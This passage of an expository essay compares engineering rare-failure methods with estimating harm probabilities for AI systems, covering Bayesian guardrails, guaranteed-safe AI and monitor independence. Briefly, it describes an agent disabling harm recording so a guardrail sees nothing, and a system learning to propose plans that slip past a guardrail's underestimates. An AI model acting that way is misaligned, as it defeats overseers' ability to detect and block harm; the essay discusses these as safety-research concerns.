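| 1 | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,550 |

Splitting has the lower loss on two models and roughly ties with QLD on the third when the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. QLD has the lower loss on all three when underestimates are penalized more, because it tends to overestimate. On the one-layer model with Python code ending in a colon, for instance, QLD's losses under the two penalties are about what it would get by overestimating every token's probability by a factor of 550 to 1,000. But QLD doesn't always overestimate. Hexadecimal strings account for more than 90% of its average loss at α = 2 on the two-layer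 model, and a loss that large is possible only if some estimates were far too low.

Importance sampling, which performed best in 2024, now comes last on every line of the table, mostly because of how zeros are treated. At α = 2 and the ε used here, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 3,000 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 300,000 when it is 10⁻⁷. A smaller ε would make importance sampling look even worse and a larger one better, so the size of its losses depends partly on the choice of ε. In practice, a zero may do less damage than the table suggests, because the user can see that the search found nothing, whereas nothing about a nonzero estimate shows that it is 500 times too high or too low.

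The choice of ε also affects the supposedly even-handed comparison at α = 1.5. When the true probability is 10⁻⁹, an estimate a thousand times too high has a loss of 59, compared with only 26 for one a thousand times too low and 30 for an estimate of zero. For the rarest tokens, which appeared between 5 and 19 times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, always answering zero would give a loss between 33 and 69. QLD did worse than this, with average losses between 95 and 139, while splitting did better, averaging about 18. Splitting also beat QLD on all three models when Parulekar and Liu used the squared error of the logarithms, which doesn't involve ε.

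For more common tokens the advantage shrinks or reverses. Among tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, which have probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD had the lower loss at α = 1.5 on the two-layer and four-layer models. The reference values are less precise for very rare tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 2³² runs, which gives a standard error of 48%. This uncertainty is small compared with estimation errors of a factor of a hundred, but it would matter for a more accurate method.

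The right α depends on what the estimate is for. Parulekar and Liu suggest values from 3 to 6 for an audit of catastrophic risks, where a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. In such an audit, a method that overestimates by several hundred times can be useful, but only if its estimate still falls below the acceptable level.

These results all come from single tokens and tiny models, and nobody has shown that they hold for current models. Other studies look at more realistic outputs. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt by steering it towards unsafe answers and reweighting the results. Jones and colleagues (2025) apply extreme value theory to a smaller set of test prompts to forecast how much rare failures will increase with the scale of deployment. Harms that unfold over many steps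 are even harder to estimate.

### Adversarial examples as design points

The parallel with FORM is closer for image classifiers, because their inputs are continuous. An adversarial example is an image with a small change that makes the classifier mislabel it. If the random inputs are one image plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the nearest adversarial example is the design point, and its distance from the image, divided by σ, is β.

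*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses this relation in reverse. For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise determines the distance to the nearest error. An error rate of 1% with σ = 0.1 means β = 2.33 and a distance of about 0.23. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, a typical noisy copy is about 39 away from the original, so the nearest error can be much closer than a typical noisy copy even when the classifier gets most noisy copies right. Experiments on several neural networks gave results close to the linear formula. This is encouraging for FORM, but the comparison requires a measured error rate, so it doesn't show whether the formula holds for failures too rare to sample.

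A separate line of work studies those rarer failures. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Webb and colleagues (2018) with the now standard definition of failure probability, the probability that random noise makes some wrong class score at least as high as the right one. Webb and colleagues estimated this probability by multilevel splitting, while *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* treats its complement as a quantity to maximize. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) used a splitting method to test whether the failure probability is below a set level, the form a safety requirement would usually take.

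Gradients generally take less computation to obtain for neural networks than for most finite-element programs. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, used gradients to guide the samples in a method related to splitting. They first tested it on a linear function with a known failure probability, with 200 runs per setting. When that probability was 10⁻⁶, gradients helped with few model calls, but the difference vanished with more. At 10⁻¹², the gradient methods remained clearly better. A linear function is useful for checking the code, but it is an easy case for this comparison because FORM would get the exact answer from a single gradient.

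Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, centre importance sampling on a design point found with adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that search for adversarial examples. They compare the results with FORM, SORM and other sampling methods, and report accurate estimates for a variety of models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They acknowledge that the method can't handle the much larger images of ImageNet and that it depends on how well the attack works. A poor attack can lead to sampling around the wrong design point, a problem engineers have long faced.

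Engineers can use *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package from the French defence and electronics company Thales, to apply FORM and importance sampling to their own neural-network classifiers with noisy inputs. They can search for the most probable failure point with adversarial attacks or a Newton method.

In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues address the risk of a missed point more directly. They use mixed integer programming to find a set of "dominating points" for importance sampling, chosen so that every failure lies beyond the tangent plane at one of them. For a network built from piecewise-linear units, this method can in principle prove that no nearer failure exists, which a gradient search or an adversarial attack can't do. The proof applies only to the network, so if engineers have fitted that network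 to a slower model of a real system, the real system's nearest failure may be different.

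## Harm probabilities computed from approximate world models

Whether a language model's output leads to harm depends on what happens next, such as how a power grid responds to a command or what a reader does with an answer. Some researchers propose to model these effects, use the result to compute the probability of harm, and let an AI system act only if that probability is low enough. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

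### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most general version of the idea, which surrounds the AI system with three components.

- The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and can include a limit on the probability of harm.
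- The verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

All three have counterparts in structural reliability. The specification corresponds to the limit-state function, and the world model corresponds to the finite-element model together with the distributions of loads and strengths. FORM would be a verifier, but usually a weak one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to check, and they call for level 8 or above. At level 9, the true failure probability under the world model can't exceed the reported one. FORM meets this condition when the failure domain is convex, but otherwise its error has no known bound.

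They don't think testing alone can provide enough assurance. In their simplest example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering that distance without help. The inference also no longer holds if other drivers start to behave differently around self-driving cars.

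### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses many world models, which it calls theories, because any single one may be wrong. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers according to how well the theory predicts the data. The result is the theory's posterior probability. A guardrail, a program that blocks risky actions, computes the probability of harm under each plausible theory and uses the highest.

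To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's figure is never below the true probability of harm.

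Suppose there are three theories, and the permitted harm probability is 10⁻⁶.

| Theory | Posterior | Fraction compared with α | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 10⁻⁸ |
| B | 0.09 | 0.091 | 10⁻⁷ |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻³ |

With α = 0.05, the guardrail drops theory C, reports 10⁻⁷ and permits the action. With α = 0.005, it keeps theory C, reports 10⁻³ and blocks the action. If the three theories started with equal weights, the guarantee holds with about 85% probability in the first case and 98.5% in the second.

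Neither guarantee is strong enough for a limit of one in a million. The first bound can fail with probability δ, so we know only that the total probability of harm is at most the reported figure plus δ. Keeping that sum below 10⁻⁶ would require α to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ even with only three theories, and the guardrail would have to consider almost every conceivable theory. The second bound, for independent data, needs no α but holds only after an unknown number of observations.

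Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on an "exploding bandit", a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the game ends. There are 1,024 possible theories of the rewards, one of which is true by construction. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected any, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true harm probability was 50%.

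Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit on the probability of harm was 10% per action. A game lasts up to 25 steps, and 25 actions at that limit have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Risk also accumulates under smaller limits. A million independent actions, each with a 10⁻⁶ probability of harm, have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

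### What the successors have computed

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the search over theories with one neural network trained to approximate Bayesian predictions. The guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the answer if the logarithm of their ratio exceeds a threshold. This rule limits how much an answer can multiply the odds of harm, but not how high those odds can be. Raising the probability of harm from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ gives a log ratio of about 0.7, and so does raising it from 1% to 2%.

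The main theorem in the 2026 paper bounds a different probability, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. This chance is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones that fit the training target about equally well, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards them, but they do not measure either one. They also give only a list of requirements for preparing the training data, which is an essential step, so there is no finished system whose harm probability anyone could compute.

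The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme based on the guaranteed-safe approach. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in May 2026 that it had moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" now seemed less likely. Specifications can still limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, but the first applications are in cybersecurity, where the system to be modelled is mostly software.

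Researchers in this work have therefore computed harm probabilities only for toy problems such as the exploding bandit, where the probabilities are around 10% or 50%. Nobody has shown that a figure of 10⁻⁶ from a world model of an AI system's surroundings would be accurate.

### One missed route

Suppose a regulator permits an action if its harm probability is at most 10⁻⁶. A FORM search of the world model finds one route to harm, with a design point at β = 5, giving an estimated harm probability of Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. This is less than a third of the limit, so the action goes ahead.

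The search has missed a second route at β = 4.5, which adds 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. If both boundaries are flat and the two routes rarely occur together, the total is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is 13 times the reported probability and 3.7 times the limit. Any missed route closer than β = 4.82 would have put the action over the limit, so the reported figure justifies the decision only if someone has ruled out all such routes.

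If the world model contains the second route and the search missed it, random sampling will expose the error. Three million runs would produce about 11 harms on average, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 60,000. At one second per run, a thousand computers would finish in 50 minutes. If each run used a structural model that takes an hour, the same computers would need 125 days.

If the world model omits the route, all three million runs will omit it. A better search method can't help either, because the error is in the model.

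### How far the comparison with structures holds

There is direct evidence that AI developers overlook routes to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined classifiers that screen text for harmful content, built on three language models. It defined harmful regions in each classifier's internal representation and checked mathematically whether the classifier would flag everything in them, rather than testing individual texts. Every classifier failed to flag some points in these regions. Some of these points may not correspond to any text a person could write, and finding them doesn't show how often a user would reach one.

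Even when a component is verified, most of the risk can also lie outside the model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its landing software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

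Wrongly assuming independence can cause large errors in estimated failure probabilities for AI systems, for the same mathematical reason as for structures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and do so independently, both fail together at most once in n² cases. With independent misses, two monitors that each miss one harmful action in a thousand would both miss one in a million. But if a tenth of the harmful actions that get past the first monitor also get past the second, both miss one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Monitors trained on similar data plausibly share blind spots, but the size of the overlap has to be measured. Parulekar and Liu's experiments on small language models show that activations can be both dependent and heavy-tailed.

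The concern about many variables rests more on analogy. FORM's error on a surface with 99 mild curvatures is a mathematical fact, but nobody has measured the curvature of harm boundaries in a realistic world model. Those boundaries could curve in only a few directions, like the tsunami model's boundary. A simpler problem is that there may be many separate routes to harm. A thousand routes with a probability of 10⁻⁸ each add up to 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the limit in the example, but a report on only the most probable route would look reassuring.

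Errors in the world model may be the most serious problem. Dalrymple and colleagues account for them with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and the system is provably safe under the model, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 1,000 steps and ε = 10⁻⁴, this bound is only 90.5%. For model error to add less than 10⁻⁶ to the bound on failure probability over the same 1,000 steps, ε would have to be below 10⁻⁹. Establishing that by observation alone would take about three billion steps without an error.

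The Bayesian methods also have this problem. The 2024 bounds hold only if the prior gives the true theory some weight, and the 2026 guarantee is relative to what the training data and prior imply, which may not include the relevant hazard. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines the safe set, the states from which an AI agent can still avoid harm, within the agent's learned representation of the world. If that representation leaves out a hazard, the guardrail can't distinguish two situations that differ only in that hazard.

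What counts as harm is also in question. Bengio and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that the data can't distinguish a theory of when harm occurs from a theory of when someone records it, as long as the recording works. If an agent later disables the recording, the two theories make different predictions, and a guardrail that relies on the second would detect no harm.

The guaranteed-safe framework has more demanding requirements on severity than structural codes usually do. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set a risk curve that gives the permitted yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. The curve would prevent a developer from averaging a rare catastrophe with many minor incidents, but it would also require probabilities for the largest and rarest events, for which there is the least data.

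### Opponents, records and cheap reruns

Engineers have long records of wind, snow and floor loads, and physical laws that connect those loads to stresses. The inputs to an AI system depend on what its users decide to do, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. They also note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade more recently, and they credit the improvement to better theory. This is evidence that engineering models are useful in general, but it doesn't show that engineers can compute the probability of a particular collapse. Even 0.4% per decade is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, far above the probabilities that regulators might want to set for AI.

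A person trying to misuse an AI system looks for its nearest failure, whereas snow falls on a roof regardless of which beam is weakest. The probability of that failure under random inputs therefore matters little. Suppose one user in 10,000 searches for a harmful output and one in ten of those succeeds. The probability of harm per user is then 10⁻⁵, even if random inputs almost never cause it.

An AI system that proposes many plans can also get some past the guardrail because their harm probabilities are underestimated. Suppose it proposes 1,000 plans, each with a true harm probability of 10⁻⁵, and the estimates are right on average on a logarithmic scale but typically wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. About 23 of the plans would then receive an estimate below 10⁻⁶ by chance, and the guardrail would permit them. A system that learned which plans produce low estimates could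 propose such plans deliberately. Bengio and colleagues list such loopholes as an open problem in their 2024 paper. Structural designers face a milder version of this problem when they optimize a design against an approximate reliability calculation, as happened with the car-crash designs that missed their targets.

Software has advantages too. Developers can rerun it millions of times, restore it to an earlier state and test it on the same input twice. They can also compute the slopes with respect to all n of a neural network's continuous inputs in one backward pass instead of n + 1 runs. This makes the search for design points and the sampling checks much easier. But the advantages apply only to the network and to any part of the world model that runs as software, not to events such as elections or power cuts, which nobody can rerun in the same way.

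### Whether a conservative bound is enough

Dickson thinks that world models can at best produce estimates, and compares them to structural engineers' models of how likely a bridge is to fail. Even the engineers' estimates, he says, rely mostly on past results. For many AI risks, the data needed to start a simulation don't exist. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain. Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology needed to prove a DNA sequence harmless is far beyond the state of the art.

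This disagreement is partly about what the proposals promise. Dickson thinks their advocates seek guaranteed failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the framework allows probabilistic specifications, so the failure rate must be quantifiable but need not be zero.

The main reply, in Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a model can support a guarantee without being accurate in every detail. It only has to include everything that could happen, even if it also includes much that couldn't. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is good enough if the system is safe at every temperature below 50.

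Ammann applies this to viruses. She suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which doesn't require simulating a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. But Dickson mentions that someone could also cause harm by inserting a DNA sequence directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which a bound on natural infection doesn't cover. A conservative model can therefore miss a hazard, and a proof within the model can't show that the model's list of hazards is complete.

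The bound must also be low enough to permit useful actions. One critic, who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that such bounds are feasible for non-trivial safety properties. In the exploding bandit, for example, the most cautious guardrail was safe mainly because it blocked nearly everything. The chi-square bound on failure probability is also too conservative when there are many variables.

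Ammann also proposes to guarantee safety only for short periods. A monitor would compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverged. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover after the next two steps. The same critic objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems too strong, because every guarantee depends on a model, and engineers also inspect structures that pass their calculations. But a monitor helps only if the first sign of trouble comes early enough for the backup to act.

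Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She thinks it works better for electrical grids, supply chains and software, where the relevant science exists. Conservative bounds are most credible there, because experts can list the hazards and check the assumptions one at a time. The critics' case is stronger for a general-purpose assistant, because its possible effects include almost anything its users might do.

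### What a report should disclose

Dalrymple and colleagues observe that developers in other safety-critical industries must state every assumption behind a computed risk, so that regulators and the public can challenge it. A useful report of a harm probability computed from a world model would include the following.

1. **The event.** What counts as harm, how severe it must be, and whether the probability is per action, per user or per year.
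2. **The inputs.** The assumed distributions and dependence, the data behind them, and the point beyond which the tails are extrapolation.
3. **The search.** Every route found, with its β and its contribution, as well as the number of starting points and how many of them led to each route.
4. **The check.** The result of a second method that doesn't rely on the same design points, with the number of runs and of observed harms.
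5. **The errors.** Separate figures for sampling error, for the approximation of the boundary and for the chance that the world model is wrong. For a Bayesian bound, this includes α, δ and the assumed prior weight of the true theory.
6. **The selection.** How many plans the system proposed before one passed, and whether it had access to the estimator during training.
7. **The exclusions.** Hazards that the model leaves out, such as deliberate misuse, mistakes by operators and interactions with other AI systems.

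In the example with the missed route, a regulator given only "2.9 × 10⁻⁷, below the limit of 10⁻⁶" would have little basis for judging whether to trust the decision. A better report would explain that the figure comes from one route at β = 5, that a missed route closer than 4.82 would reverse the decision, and that nobody has yet sampled the model to look for one. The regulator could then ask for the three million runs before permitting the action.
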